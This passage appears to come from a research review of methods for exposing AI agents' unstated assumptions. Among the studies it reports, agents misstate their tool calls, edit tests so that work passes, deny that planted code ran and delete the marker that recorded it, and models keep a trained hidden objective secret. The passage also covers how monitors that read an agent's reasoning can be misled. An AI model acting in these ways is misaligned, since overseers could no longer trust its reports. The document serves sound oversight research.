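Vispute and Kadam, who work at Oracle, propose the Agent Execution Record, a format for agents that work without supervision. Its main purpose is to let a company compare the reasoning in thousands of runs. Their example is an agent that investigates failed database connections.

| Part of the record | What it contains | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope | What started the run, whose authority the agent has, and which documents it retrieved | A ticket about failed connections |
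| Plans | Each version of the plan and the step that caused a revision | A new plan after step 2 finds a fault on one machine |
| Steps | Intent, tool calls, observation and inference | Look up the database's addresses, then rule out a naming fault |
| Verdict | The conclusion, a confidence score, supporting steps and rejected alternatives | The machine ran out of memory |
| Metadata | Duration, cost and results of later checks | A score for how well the record matches the tool calls |

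"Observation" here means the agent's interpretation of a result, which the record keeps separate from the result. The format has no field for assumptions, but the fields for intent and rejected alternatives hold some of the same information. The format mainly affects the third and fourth stages, because the agent has to fill in the fields at every step and software stores them outside the agent's context window.

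Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that the agent fills in the reasoning fields itself, so it may construct a neat story afterwards or write plausible but empty text. They also acknowledge that a prompt for structured reasoning may simply produce more words. They defend such notes because some structured reasoning is more useful than none, and because medicine and law also rely on notes that people write about their own decisions. Researchers can also test the notes, for example by checking whether agents that claim to have ruled out a naming fault ever ran a relevant command.

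The third argument is the strongest. The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study explained their own choices badly, which makes the comparison with medicine weaker than it looks. A doctor's notes are useful partly because a colleague can examine the patient again.

Vispute and Kadam allow that kind of second look by adding a record at the transport layer, where the agent's requests pass to its tools. A wrapper around each tool server logs every request and response, a hook logs every shell command before it runs, and a background program watches for changed files. The agent can read these logs but can't alter them. After the run, another program compares them with the agent's own record and calculates a fidelity score between 0 and 1, which falls if the agent invented a call, hid one or misreported its inputs. In one deployment, the agent reported searching in Montreal when its request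 had specified Ashburn.

The score doesn't cover the agent's reasoning, so it can miss unstated assumptions like the one in the database example. In step 1, the agent looks up the database's name and gets three addresses. It records that all three are "responding", and the verdict later cites this step to reject a network fault because all machines were reachable. But a lookup returns addresses without contacting the machines, so the agent only assumed they were reachable. The assumption may have been correct, but the record doesn't mark it as one, and the step would pass every transport-layer check because the lookup did happen.

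An independent log can also mislead if nobody reads the agent's account beside it. *Truthgate* (2026) gave a small coding agent tasks with contradictory tests, so that no honest solution could pass. Nine runs counted as false claims of success when labeled from the software's log alone. In all nine, the agent had edited the contradictory test and said so in its report.

Vispute and Kadam have so far published a plan for evaluating the format but no accuracy results. The format's link to a numbered step is useful for an assumption log because an entry could name the step that tested the assumption or state that no step did. In the database example, a reviewer who followed the link would find only a lookup.

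### Rewarding honest reports

Training can act on the last stage by changing how admissions affect the agent's reward. If a single reward covers the whole response, admitting a shortcut may lower it. OpenAI's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar and colleagues, 2025) uses two separate rewards. The model first gives its answer, then writes a confession, which is a separate report on what it did. The confession is rewarded only for honesty, and admitting a fault in it does not lower the reward for the answer.

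According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), confessions had low false-negative rates, meaning they seldom left out misbehaviour. But researchers can count a false negative only if they already know the misbehaviour occurred, so the result doesn't extend to assumptions nobody has identified. *Split Personality Training* builds on confessions by putting the honest reporter in a separate set of weights, which stays off while the model does its main task. Training the reporter therefore can't change how the model does that task.

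Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) reached a similar goal with far simpler training in *Spilling the Beans*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which the model answered a school-level question and then said truthfully whether its answer was correct. Half of the answers were wrong. They then gave the model long tasks with a hidden objective and told it to keep the objective secret. In one task, it had to book every flight with American Airlines even though that cost far more.

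When questioned afterwards, the original model always denied having a hidden objective, so the F1 score for detecting one was 0. The fine-tuned model scored 0.98 and rarely reported a hidden objective when it had none. It also revealed between 28% and 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task. Wording also affected the answers, with an open question such as "What is your secret objective?" producing more denials than a series of questions that began with multiple choice.

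After the training, the model carried out its hidden objectives as often as before. As a side effect, it followed its system instructions less often when a user's request conflicted with them, in 61% of cases compared with 72%.

Prompting more confessions can also produce more false ones. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B admitted to four traits nobody had trained into it, such as inventing citations, in 17.5% to 20.0% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so in 2.5% or fewer. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a control model that confessed in detail to goals it didn't have, taking the specifics largely from the question. An agent pressed to list assumptions could invent entries in the same way, which would lower the log's precision.

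The grader also needs evidence. Yang and colleagues point out that a grader who credits an agent's claims without checking the supporting records rewards the report instead of the work, and that training on such feedback may reinforce the habit.

### What an honesty reward cannot supply

An agent can only admit what it can identify. Li and colleagues tested a related idea using hard questions that GPT-4.1 always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. In one set of training examples, the model correctly said that its usual answer was false. In another, it defended that answer, which it took to be true. Training on the first set largely failed to make the model reveal hidden objectives, while training on the second worked much better. The model seems to have carried over to new situations a habit of reporting its own view, whether or not that view was correct.

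In the case of the login system, this training might make an agent admit that it knew MD5 was unsafe, but it would do little for an agent that never treated hashing as a choice. The hidden objectives were also written in the prompt, and Li and colleagues caution that a model may be unable to describe a goal it picked up in training. A default like MD5 is closer to a goal picked up in training than to one written in the prompt.

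Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, found a related limit in reinforcement learning, which makes a model's higher-scoring responses more likely. Rewarding admissions of failure could increase or restore them only if the model still produced some, because otherwise there was nothing to reward. Suppose an agent lists its hashing method in one log out of 1,000, and training samples 16 logs for each task. The chance that at least one contains the entry is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%. If the agent lists it in one log out of ten, the chance is 81%.

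Training can accidentally make a model less likely to admit its failures. Feng and colleagues trained a small model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles with the same procedure, which rewarded only correct solutions. The share of puzzles solved stayed between 34% and 49%, but the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. Penalizing drift from the starting model on failed attempts roughly halved the spread in admission rates, though the model solved somewhat fewer puzzles. An updated agent could therefore write equally good code but keep a much worse log.

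Agents may need separate training to notice their failures. When Feng and colleagues added examples of a model checking its answer on a grid puzzle to the training data, the trained model began to check its work and identify failures, which it had rarely done before. But on the arithmetic puzzles, telling the model that its attempt was wrong didn't make its admissions of failure more consistent. Supplying the first words of an admission had a larger effect.

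Better reporting can raise recall only up to the limit set by the first two stages. In the earlier example, where 80% of the agent's remaining assumptions pass each of the five stages, training that made the last three stages perfect would raise recall from 0.33 to 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64.

Rewarding agents for complete lists could help them notice more of their assumptions, but it would reward more than honesty. Under a reward for honesty alone, an accurate log gets full marks even if the agent overlooked MD5. To mark the log down, the grader needs a reference list that includes MD5, so someone or something other than the agent has to notice it first.

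## Outside readers of an agent's reasoning and output

An outside reader is a person or model, other than the agent that did the work, that examines the agent's reasoning, actions or output. Such a reader can see that the login code uses MD5 and ask whether the request called for it, even if the agent never treated hashing as a choice. Outside reading is therefore one of the few ways to find assumptions that honesty training can't get the agent to disclose.

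Only one of the studies below measures how well readers find assumptions, and it covers short programs. The others deal with steps in an argument, security incidents, broken rules and claims in final reports.

### Extracting premises step by step

A reader can look for assumptions systematically by asking what each step of the agent's reasoning needs in order to hold:

1. Give a second model the task, the reasoning trace, the action log and the output.
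2. Split the reasoning into steps.
3. List the premises each step needs.
4. Mark each premise as stated in the task, observed in a tool result, derived from earlier steps, or unsupported.
5. Report the unsupported premises.

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent in 2026, "How much did our sales grow last year?" The agent looks in a folder and reasons in three steps. It decides to use the spreadsheet sales_v2.xlsx, reads sales of £400,000 for 2024 and £460,000 for 2025, and concludes that sales grew by 15%.

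| Step | Premise | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The folder contains sales_v2.xlsx | Observed in the file listing |
| 1 | No newer version exists elsewhere | Unsupported |
| 2 | The question is about sales, not profit | Stated in the task |
| 2 | The file gives totals of £400,000 and £460,000 | Observed in the file |
| 2 | "Last year" means the calendar year, not the shop's financial year | Unsupported |
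| 2 | Both totals treat refunds the same way | Unsupported |
| 3 | Sales rose by £60,000 | Derived from step 2 |

The reader would report three unsupported premises. The arithmetic in step 3 is correct, but the answer is still wrong if the owner meant the financial year. The reader therefore needs to record which steps depend on which premises, so that the owner can see what a wrong premise would affect.

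An outside reader should use the action log to decide whether to mark a premise as "observed". In Vispute and Kadam's database example, the agent wrote that three machines were "responding" after a lookup that never contacted them. A reader who relied on the agent's wording would mark that premise as observed, even though the log shows it was unsupported.

Some assumptions don't belong to any written step. The owner may want growth after inflation, but none of the three steps mentions inflation, so the reader also has to ask which assumptions the final answer depends on. When the agent makes a choice, such as hashing passwords with MD5, the reader has to restate it as a claim, such as "MD5 is secure enough for this site", before looking for support.

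An outside reader, too, could list unsupported premises without end, as in McCarthy's rowboat problem, so it should report one only if it has a realistic alternative that would change the answer.

### Premise links and formal logic

Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) developed a version of this method for mathematics in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*. A model links each step of a solution to the earlier steps it relies on, and a checker then judges the step using those premises instead of the whole solution. Even open models found about 90% of the premises. Checking steps this way raised the accuracy of error identification by 6 to 16 percentage points.

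The 90% figure measures recall on links between statements already in the text. A mathematics problem normally states everything the solver needs, so the test contains few missing premises. In the sales example, the method should easily link step 3 to step 2, but no earlier statement gives the premise about the financial year, so the method cannot link to it.

*VeriCoT* (2025) translates each step of the reasoning into first-order logic, a precise language for statements about objects and their properties. An automated solver then checks whether the step follows from its premises, which can come from the source text, earlier steps or common sense. In tests on logic puzzles, legal questions and biomedical questions, passing this check was a good sign that the final answer was correct.

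Common-sense premises need the most attention in an assumption list. "The file in the folder is the current one" could easily pass as common sense, and the solver would then confirm that the rest follows. Such a proof shows only that the conclusion holds if the premises do, so a reader compiling an assumption list should include the common-sense premises along with the unsupported ones.

### Reading the finished code

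AssumptionMiner needs no reasoning trace. Wu says the model produces the list of assumptions in the same step as the code, but the published algorithm, like the audit prompt described earlier, starts from the request and the finished code. The results therefore show how well a model finds assumptions in finished code, not how well an agent records them while it works.

The benchmark contains 180 Python tasks. Of these, 150 come from HumanEval and MBPP, two widely used sets of programming exercises, and Wu wrote the other 30 to cover areas such as storage and authentication. The programs average fewer than 11 lines. GPT-4o wrote the reference lists, which contain 676 assumptions after checking, an average of 3.8 per program.

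The first two rows below are simple software baselines, and the others are language models. Recall, precision and the first F1 score require only a matching category, while the last column requires the entry to name the same decision.

| Reader | Recall | Precision | F1 by category | F1 by exact decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments in the code only | 0.176 | 0.312 | 0.225 | 0.079 |
| Hand-written code patterns | 0.044 | 0.476 | 0.081 | 0.019 |
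| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0.468 | 0.810 | 0.593 | 0.463 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 0.732 | 0.814 | 0.771 | 0.565 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.753 | 0.797 | 0.774 | 0.654 |
| Qwen 32B and DeepSeek combined | 0.823 | 0.810 | 0.816 | 0.662 |
| GPT-4o | 0.905 | 0.864 | 0.884 | 0.806 |

Among the models that didn't help write the reference lists, the combined pair did best. Combining the two clearly helps with categories, but it adds only 0.008 to Qwen's score for naming the actual decision.

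Part of the reason may be that Wu's method of combining the models keeps at most one entry per category for each program. For a program that finds two numbers that add up to a target, what happens when several pairs fit and what happens when none does are both error-policy decisions, so the method can report only one of them. Based on the published category frequencies, this rule limits recall to about 0.87.

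The exact-decision scores are approximate. Software counts two descriptions as a match when their similarity in meaning is above a set threshold. Wu chose the threshold using 30 hand-labelled pairs, and at the best setting the software agreed with the labels on 24 of them.

GPT-4o's score is inflated because it was compared with its own lists, but the comparison does show how much a reader's list can vary. With the same prompt and a setting meant to minimise randomness, GPT-4o missed 64 of the 676 reference assumptions when the lists were matched by category, and its recall was 0.825 when they were matched by exact decision. The matching software may account for some of the misses, but a user who asks the same model twice shouldn't expect identical lists.

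The assumptions that mattered most in the login example belong to the benchmark's rarest categories: security, with five assumptions, and storage, with eight. Based on its published rates, DeepSeek found four of the five security assumptions and raised six false alarms. Qwen 32B found three and raised four false alarms. These samples are too small to estimate how often a reader would notice MD5 in real projects.

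### What the reference list leaves out

Wu's two human reviewers judged a list that GPT-4o had written, including each entry's category and the lines of code it pointed to. They added no entries, and Wu does not describe them looking for missing ones. They checked only the 30 new tasks, so nobody checked the other 567 entries by hand.

This affects both scores. A model isn't penalised for missing an assumption that GPT-4o also missed. If it finds that assumption, the scoring counts the entry as a mistake unless it happens to match another reference entry. Wu's benchmark therefore favours models that find the same assumptions as GPT-4o.

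A useful entry must also point to the right code. Wu counted a location as correct if the lines it shared with the reference made up at least half of the lines covered by the two combined. On the 109 human-checked entries, the default method was correct 56.9% of the time, a simple keyword search 60.6%, and a version that used Qwen 32B 64.2%. Even with the best method, a developer following an entry would often see the wrong lines or a region that is too broad.

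Wu also tested what happens when a developer changes an assumption. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different), targeted revisions differed from the original program by 0.244, compared with 0.549 for full rewrites. However, only 83.3% of the targeted revisions were valid Python, while every full rewrite was. Most failures occurred because changing one assumption broke code tied to another. For example, switching from MD5 to bcrypt can break the code that handles a wrong password. The study didn't test whether seeing the lists improves developers' decisions.

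### Comparing the report with the whole run

*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of a final report with the rest of the same run. The paper concerns a security problem that starts with an assumption. When a Python program imports a module (a file of reusable code), Python may search the current folder before its own library. An agent that imports a standard module while working in an untrusted folder is therefore assuming that nobody has put a file with the same name there.

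The researchers placed such a file beside a harmless data file and gave 15 models a one-sentence data-processing task. If an agent loaded the planted file, the file wrote a marker to disk and then loaded the real module, so the task continued normally. Each model had six trials. In half of them, the planted file replaced a module that agents usually import themselves, and in the other half, one that other libraries import in the background. The planted code ran in 62 of the 90 trials.

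| Evidence available in the 62 trials | Trials |
|---|---|
| The final report mentioned the security issue | 13 |
| The agent's text showed awareness of a risk at some point in the run | 46 |
| The agent had displayed the planted file before it first ran | 59 |

In at least 33 trials, a reader of the full run would have found a concern that the final report left out. An attentive reader might do even better, because the agent had opened the suspicious file in almost every trial (third row), whether or not it commented on the file.

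These figures show what was available to a reader. The researchers identified awareness using fixed rules and manual coding, so the study doesn't test whether a model given the same records would have found it. The measure of awareness is also broad, because it includes remarks about the file's side effect or about the trial being a test. Agents explicitly recognised the name conflict in only 28 of the 62 trials.

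Background imports were especially hard to notice. The planted code ran in 39 of 45 trials with a background import and 23 of 45 with a direct one. By the time the code first ran, agents had recognised the conflict in 7 of the background-import trials and 22 of the direct-import trials. In one trial, Qwen3.8-Max wrote that it should not run the file, then used a library that loaded it. The agent relied on the unsupported premise that none of its libraries would import the file. It never wrote that premise down, so a reader could supply it only by knowing how Python finds modules.

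In three of the 13 reports that mentioned the issue, the agent denied that the planted code had run, although a file monitor outside its control had recorded the code running 2, 6 and 19 times. In ten trials, the agent had deleted or overwritten the marker by the end. A reader who compared the report with the final state of the folder could have missed those incidents, which is a good reason to give readers a log that the agent can't alter.

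### When there is little reasoning to read

Users can often give an outside reader only a summary of the agent's reasoning, or none of it. Of the 5,851 coding sessions studied in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, only 670 contained any thinking text, and its median length was 40 characters. The paper notes that this text looks like summaries, and text that short can hardly explain a choice.

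A full trace can also omit what shaped the answer, as the hint experiments showed. In the module-shadowing trials, GPT-6 Astra avoided the planted code all six times by running Python outside the folder, but expressed no awareness of the risk. A reader can't tell from these runs whether the model had recognised the danger or was following a safe habit. Yang, Lu and colleagues note that models expose different amounts of reasoning, so a lack of comment doesn't prove that a model failed to notice.

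When the trace is missing or very short, outside readers have to rely more on the request and the finished work. Wu's readers had only those two, and they found many assumptions in programs of about ten lines. Nobody has shown that the method works equally well on a project with hundreds of files.

### Whether reasoning helps the reader

Giving an outside reader access to an agent's reasoning doesn't always improve its checking. Exame reports that in an AISI simulation, a GPT-6.2 Astra reader missed 19% of the records containing violations by GPT-6 Astra when given only the actions, but 51% when also given the full reasoning.

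The magazine adds that OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) doesn't state how many records the comparison included or explain why the reader did worse. The card also omits false-alarm rates, which would help show whether the reader missed more violations partly because it had become more reluctant to flag them.

By contrast, OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) reported that monitors reading a model's chain of thought worked better than monitors that saw only its actions. Longer reasoning was also generally easier to monitor. Exame mentions tests presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in which reading the reasoning revealed problems that the actions alone did not.

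These results can all be correct. An agent's reasoning gives the reader direct evidence when the agent writes that it is about to break a rule, but a plausible excuse when it writes that the rules permit what it is doing. Many assumptions resemble the excuse. A sentence such as "the user has approved access to this folder" may sound like a fact, and a reader who accepts it will see nothing wrong with the actions that follow.

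Premise extraction could reduce this risk because the reader has to find where the approval came from. A simpler precaution is to have the reader list its concerns about the actions before it reads the reasoning, and keep every concern on that list afterward. In AISI's simulation, keeping the flags from both readings would have missed at most 19% of the violations, but would probably have raised more false alarms. There are no published results for either precaution on assumption lists.

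### Shared blind spots

An outside reader is most useful when it notices assumptions the agent missed. Suppose an agent omits 60% of its consequential assumptions and a reader misses 30%. If their omissions are independent, the combined list misses 0.6 × 0.3 = 18%. If the agent also omits everything the reader misses, the combined list misses 30%, which is no better than the reader's list alone.

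Related models could easily overlook the same assumptions. If a model writes MD5 because similar code was common in its training data, a model trained on the same data may not flag it as unusual. Exame reports that AISI raised this concern about models from the same family. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI models to process the full reasoning, and AISI said the restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

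Models from different companies still miss many of the same assumptions. In Wu's benchmark, Qwen 32B missed 24.7% of the reference assumptions by category and DeepSeek missed 26.8%. If those misses had been independent, combining the two models' lists would have left 6.6% undetected (0.247 × 0.268), but it left 14.3%. Similar training could explain the overlap, but so could the assumptions themselves, since a one-line check with no distinctive wording is hard for any reader to notice.

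A fresh session of the same agent can also serve as an outside reader. The user gives it the original request and the finished work, but not the conversation or the reasoning, and asks it to explain or extend the work. Where it has to guess, the first session may have relied on something it never recorded. Dewar similarly advises showing a list of assumptions to a newcomer. This check should help most with assumptions that came from the history of the run, such as a file the agent had decided to trust. But a new session of the same model is likely to have the same habits from training, so it may accept MD5 for the same reason the first session chose it.

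### A reader that gave the agent too much credit

A reader can also look at the right evidence and judge it wrongly. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, software matched some of the agents' claims to the action log, and a model judged whether any action in the log supported each of the rest. To check the model, the researchers hand-coded 99 of its decisions without looking at its verdicts.

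| Human verdict | Model accepted the claim | Model rejected the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 29 | 7 |
| Unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The model accepted 37 of the 63 claims rejected in the human coding. It flagged the other 26 as unsupported, a recall of 41%. It flagged 33 claims in total, so its precision was 79%. The researchers balanced the sample across the model's types of verdict, so these rates may differ from its performance on all claims.

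The model and the human coding agreed on 55 of 99 claims, or 55.6%, which sounds better than it is. The formula for Cohen's kappa shows why:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Given how often each side accepted claims, chance alone would produce 45.5% agreement. Kappa is therefore (0.556 − 0.455) / (1 − 0.455), or about 0.185, which is low by the usual standards. The researchers still published the model's overall estimate that 35.3% of claims were unsupported, but they treated it as a lower bound and based no conclusions on it.

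The same study had much better results on another task, in which a model read 50 passages and listed the steps that the agent said it intended to take. Of the model's 171 entries, 138 were in the text (a precision of 0.807), and it missed nothing in 41 of the passages. Its mistakes included treating a description of a fix as a plan to carry it out.

Premise extraction involves listing the statements in a step, which resembles the task the model did well, and deciding whether the log supports a premise, which resembles the task it did badly. A lenient reader would mark an unsupported premise as observed and drop it from the list. In the sales example, a reader might see that the agent opened a file called sales_v2.xlsx and accept this as evidence that the file was current.

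The leniency could come from a preference for text by related models, since most sessions used Claude and the researchers used a Claude model to extract the plans. They planned a comparison with an unrelated open model but didn't run it.

### Checking a reader against people

Before relying on a model reader, a team can compare it with human labels on a sample of runs. The studies above suggest a procedure:

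1. Choose runs similar to those the reader will handle, and set the required recall and precision in advance.
2. Have at least two people list the assumptions in each run separately, before they see the reader's list.
3. Let them compare lists, settle their disagreements and agree on a reference list.
4. Compare the reader's list with theirs, and judge any extra entries on their merits, since the people may have missed something too.
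5. Calculate recall and precision separately, with another pair of figures for consequential assumptions.

The second step fills the gap in Wu's check. The fifth step would reveal a one-sided error like the adjudicator's, which a single agreement figure can hide.

AISI followed part of this procedure for its monitor for cheating in evaluations. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how many cases of cheating the monitor missed by testing it on cases that people had identified. Those cases may be the more obvious ones, so a monitor could do well on them and still miss subtler violations.

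Human lists have the same weakness, but two separate lists allow a rough estimate of what both people missed. If the first person lists n₁ assumptions, the second lists n₂, and m appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

If two people list 12 and 10 entries, with 8 in common, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15. Together they found 14, so about one is probably missing. The formula assumes that they overlook things independently, and it underestimates the total if they tend to miss the same entries. In Wu's results for models, applying the formula to the entries that Qwen and DeepSeek matched gives a total of about 590, well below the 676 that GPT-4o had listed.

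The team should repeat the check whenever the reader's model or prompt changes. The FaithDetector results showed that a model's recall can depend heavily on its instructions, so even a small wording change could make an old validation misleading.

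## Tests by intervention and readings of internal activations

Two careful readers can miss the same assumption, especially if the agent never wrote it down. The assumption may still show up when the agent repeats the task, when someone changes the task, or in the numbers the model computes while it works. The experiments on repeating a task deal directly with choices that a request leaves open, but only in short programs. The other experiments used exam-style questions, a simple grid game and habits planted in small models, so they are indirect evidence about assumptions.

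### Comparing several solutions

If a request leaves a choice open, a model that answers it several times may choose differently each time. Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, turned this idea into a test:

1. A model writes some inputs for the requested program, including awkward ones.
2. Software makes many more by changing them slightly, for example by adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list.
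3. The model writes several programs for the same request.
4. Software runs every program on every input.
5. If any outputs differ, the method treats the request as ambiguous. The model then compares programs that behaved differently and writes a question for the user.

One request was "Write a function to sort a list of elements", which doesn't specify a direction. If one program sorts in ascending order and another in descending order, running both on the list [3, 1, 2] reveals the difference, so nobody has to think of the ambiguity beforehand. The method then produced a single question, about the direction.

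With GPT-4, the check flagged 140 of 427 short programming tasks. After ten people answered the resulting questions, the share of tasks GPT-4 solved rose from 71.0% to 80.8%. The participants could see the tests the programs had to pass, so they knew the intended behaviour better than many real users would.

The check probably missed many open choices. It flagged a third of its tasks, whereas Wu found at least two assumptions in each of 180 programs, many of them written for exercises from the same collection. Some of the assumptions Wu found affect only speed, so comparing outputs can't detect them.

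A difference in behaviour can have other causes, such as a bug in one program. *TestJack* (2026), which audits coding benchmarks, points out that agents may recognise an unstated requirement and still skip it. Training that rewards passing tests gives no credit for untested behaviour, and harnesses often include instructions to make minimal changes. If three programs reject a negative price and two accept it, all five models may have understood that prices can't be negative.

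The login system returns a random token, so even two identical programs give different outputs, and the software has to ignore that difference. Mu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't suit programs that take files or images as input or return no value. An agent's result is often a set of changed files or a booking, which takes more work to compare than a number.

### When every solution makes the same choice

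Repeated sampling does not reveal an assumption that every solution makes. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) calls this semantic collapse. In one task, a function had to return the largest value in a list containing whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's solutions consistently returned the largest number, whole or decimal, but the tests expected the largest whole number.

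The researchers used ambiguous versions of 378 programming tasks, which other researchers had reworded. This table gives the percentage of tasks for which all of a model's programs behaved identically on the test inputs.

| Model | 5 programs | 10 programs | 25 programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.5 | 59.8 | 52.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 79.4 | 50.3 | 43.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.7 | 73.0 | 23.8 |

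Even with 25 programs, two of the three models showed no disagreement on about half of the tasks. Agreement is harmless if the model picked the reading the user wanted, but the models settled on a wrong reading in 23% to 55% of tasks when the wording was ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, compared with 10% to 16% for the original wording. "Wrong" means that the programs failed the original tests, though a real user might have accepted some of them.

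A short calculation shows why more samples help only slowly. Suppose a request has two readings and the model picks the less common one with probability q. The chance that k independent solutions all agree is:

(1 − q)ᵏ + qᵏ

If q is 5%, all ten solutions agree about 60% of the time, and all 25 agree about 28% of the time. To be 95% sure of catching a reading that appears in 1% of solutions, a team needs about 300 solutions per task. Richter and Papadakis put the cost of generating that many for the 378 short tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at over $391, compared with about $13 for ten solutions per task. If an agent uses MD5 every time, q is zero and generating more solutions will not reveal the choice.

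Raising GPT-4.1 mini's temperature from 0.2 to 1.0, which makes its output more random, reduced wrong agreement on the original tasks from 15.1% to 10.3%.

Using different models is more promising. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) recommends treating large differences in behaviour as a warning to clarify the request before continuing. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) reports that on that paper's benchmark, Orchid, two programs from the same model differed on 28% of inputs, while two from different models differed on 57%. But some of the extra disagreement may come from mistakes, and models with similar training could still all choose MD5.

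Questions based on the samples have the same blind spot. If two wrong programs differ only in how they treat an empty list, the model asks about the empty list and not about the larger misunderstanding that both programs share. Richter and Papadakis simulated a user who answered GPT-4.1 mini's questions about the ambiguous tasks. The share of tasks it solved rose from 36.4% to 51.3%, still 24.5 percentage points below its score with the original wording.

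### Creating a difference on purpose

Mitsui's method deliberately creates programs that differ, instead of relying on solutions that happen to disagree. A model first lists the points that a request leaves open. For each point, it writes two throwaway programs that should differ only on that point, and proposes an input. Software runs both programs on the input and keeps it only if the results differ. A person then picks one of the two results.

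For example, a request for a program that computes the volume of a sphere doesn't specify how to handle negative radii. Given a radius of −2, one program raises an error and another returns −33.51, so the user can see what the choice means. A radius of 3.5 wouldn't show the difference, because both programs return the same volume.

Mitsui tested this on 40 small tasks, each with one known open point that could be read two ways. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 each produced an input that separated the two readings for 37 tasks. After further checks, including whether the input isolated the intended choice, usable records remained for 34 and 36 tasks, respectively. Ordinary tests did much worse. When three models wrote 600 test suites for the same tasks, 42.7% of the suites had no test that could tell the two readings apart.

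The method still depends on someone naming the open point. In a separate trial on ten of the tasks, a model that reviewed the specification, tests and code named the point in 4 of 30 reviews. When it looked for gaps in the request instead, it named the point in all 30. However, those reviews listed a median of seven points each, and only 17.3% of all the points listed concerned the known one. Running two programs can show that a listed point affects behaviour, but not that the user cares about it.

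The functions were short, and a model had drafted the tasks. An agent could use the same approach for password storage by building one version with MD5 and one with bcrypt. The comparison would have to include the stored passwords, because login works the same way with either.

### Reversing an assumption and rerunning the task

A counterfactual test changes one thing and reruns the task to see whether the result changes. The person running it needs a candidate assumption, which could come from the agent's log or an outside reader. They add the opposite of that assumption to the task, run both versions several times and calculate:

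effect = P(outcome with the original task) − P(outcome with the opposite stated)

When the shop owner asked how much sales grew last year, the agent assumed that "last year" meant the calendar year and answered 15%. In a hypothetical test, 18 of 20 runs with the original question give 15%. When the tester adds "By last year I mean our financial year, which ended in March", only 6 of 20 do. The effect is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60, or 60 percentage points.

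With 20 runs of each version, that estimate is uncertain. Its standard error is:

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 20 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 20) ≈ 0.12

An approximate 95% interval is 0.60 ± 1.96 × 0.12, which gives 0.36 to 0.84. Newcombe's method, which works better with small samples, gives 0.30 to 0.77. The assumption clearly affects the answer, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

A single rerun would be much less informative. If the true rates were 90% and 30%, and each version were run once, the first would give the answer 15% and the second a different answer only 63% of the time (0.9 × 0.7). And if an assumption had no effect but the agent gave a certain answer in half of its runs, exactly one of the two runs would still give that answer half the time.

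In the six runs that still answered 15%, the agent may have ignored the added sentence, as the models that Liu and colleagues trained sometimes ignored a changed task. If so, the test understates how much the assumption matters, because it measures the effect of *telling* the agent that its assumption is false. A tester should read a few of those runs to see which dates the agent used.

The added sentence could also change the answer by drawing attention to dates. A third set of 20 runs can check this by adding a sentence that states the original assumption, "By last year I mean the calendar year." If about 18 of those runs also give 15%, drawing attention to dates probably had little effect.

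Testing one assumption at a time can miss an agent's dependence on a combination of assumptions. Suppose the owner's folder holds two copies of the sales figures, and the agent needs only one of them to be correct. Reversing the assumption about one copy changes nothing because the agent uses the other. Only a test that reverses both assumptions would reveal the dependence.

### Comparing what changes an answer with what the model cites

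Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, used counterfactual tests to check models' explanations. They changed information already in each question, whereas planted-hint experiments add an influence. GPT-4o listed the concepts in each question, such as a patient's symptoms or a job candidate's age, and wrote new versions with one concept altered or removed. The model being tested answered each version 50 times.

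They calculated two numbers for each concept. The first is its effect, which measures how far the distribution of answers moves:

effect = average of KL(answers to changed question, answers to original question)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The average covers every changed version of the concept. The other number is the mention rate, which is how often the model's explanations imply that the concept influenced the answer. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two numbers across all concepts. It is close to 1 if the explanations mostly cite the concepts with the largest effects.

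In one medical question, a young woman had collapsed at cheerleading practice, denied being underweight and refused treatment. The model had to choose her long-term care.

| Concept | Effect, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Mention rate, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Effect, GPT-4o | Mention rate, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental status on arrival | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Vital signs on arrival | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
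| Refusal of further treatment | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.44 |

The patient's mental status affected Claude's answer more than any other concept, but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations. It always mentioned her vital signs, which had much less effect. Across 30 medical questions, the average faithfulness score was 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Another question asked which of two volunteers, a rich man and a low-income man, was incompetent. The models nearly always chose "undetermined", and the GPT models explained that the question was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the information about income, both GPT models often picked the man who had asked for help. The information about income had contributed to their "undetermined" answers, but their explanations left it out.

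These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the samples were small. The 90% interval for Claude's medical score runs from 0.01 to 0.59, so the ranking is uncertain. The method also has trouble with concepts that usually occur together.

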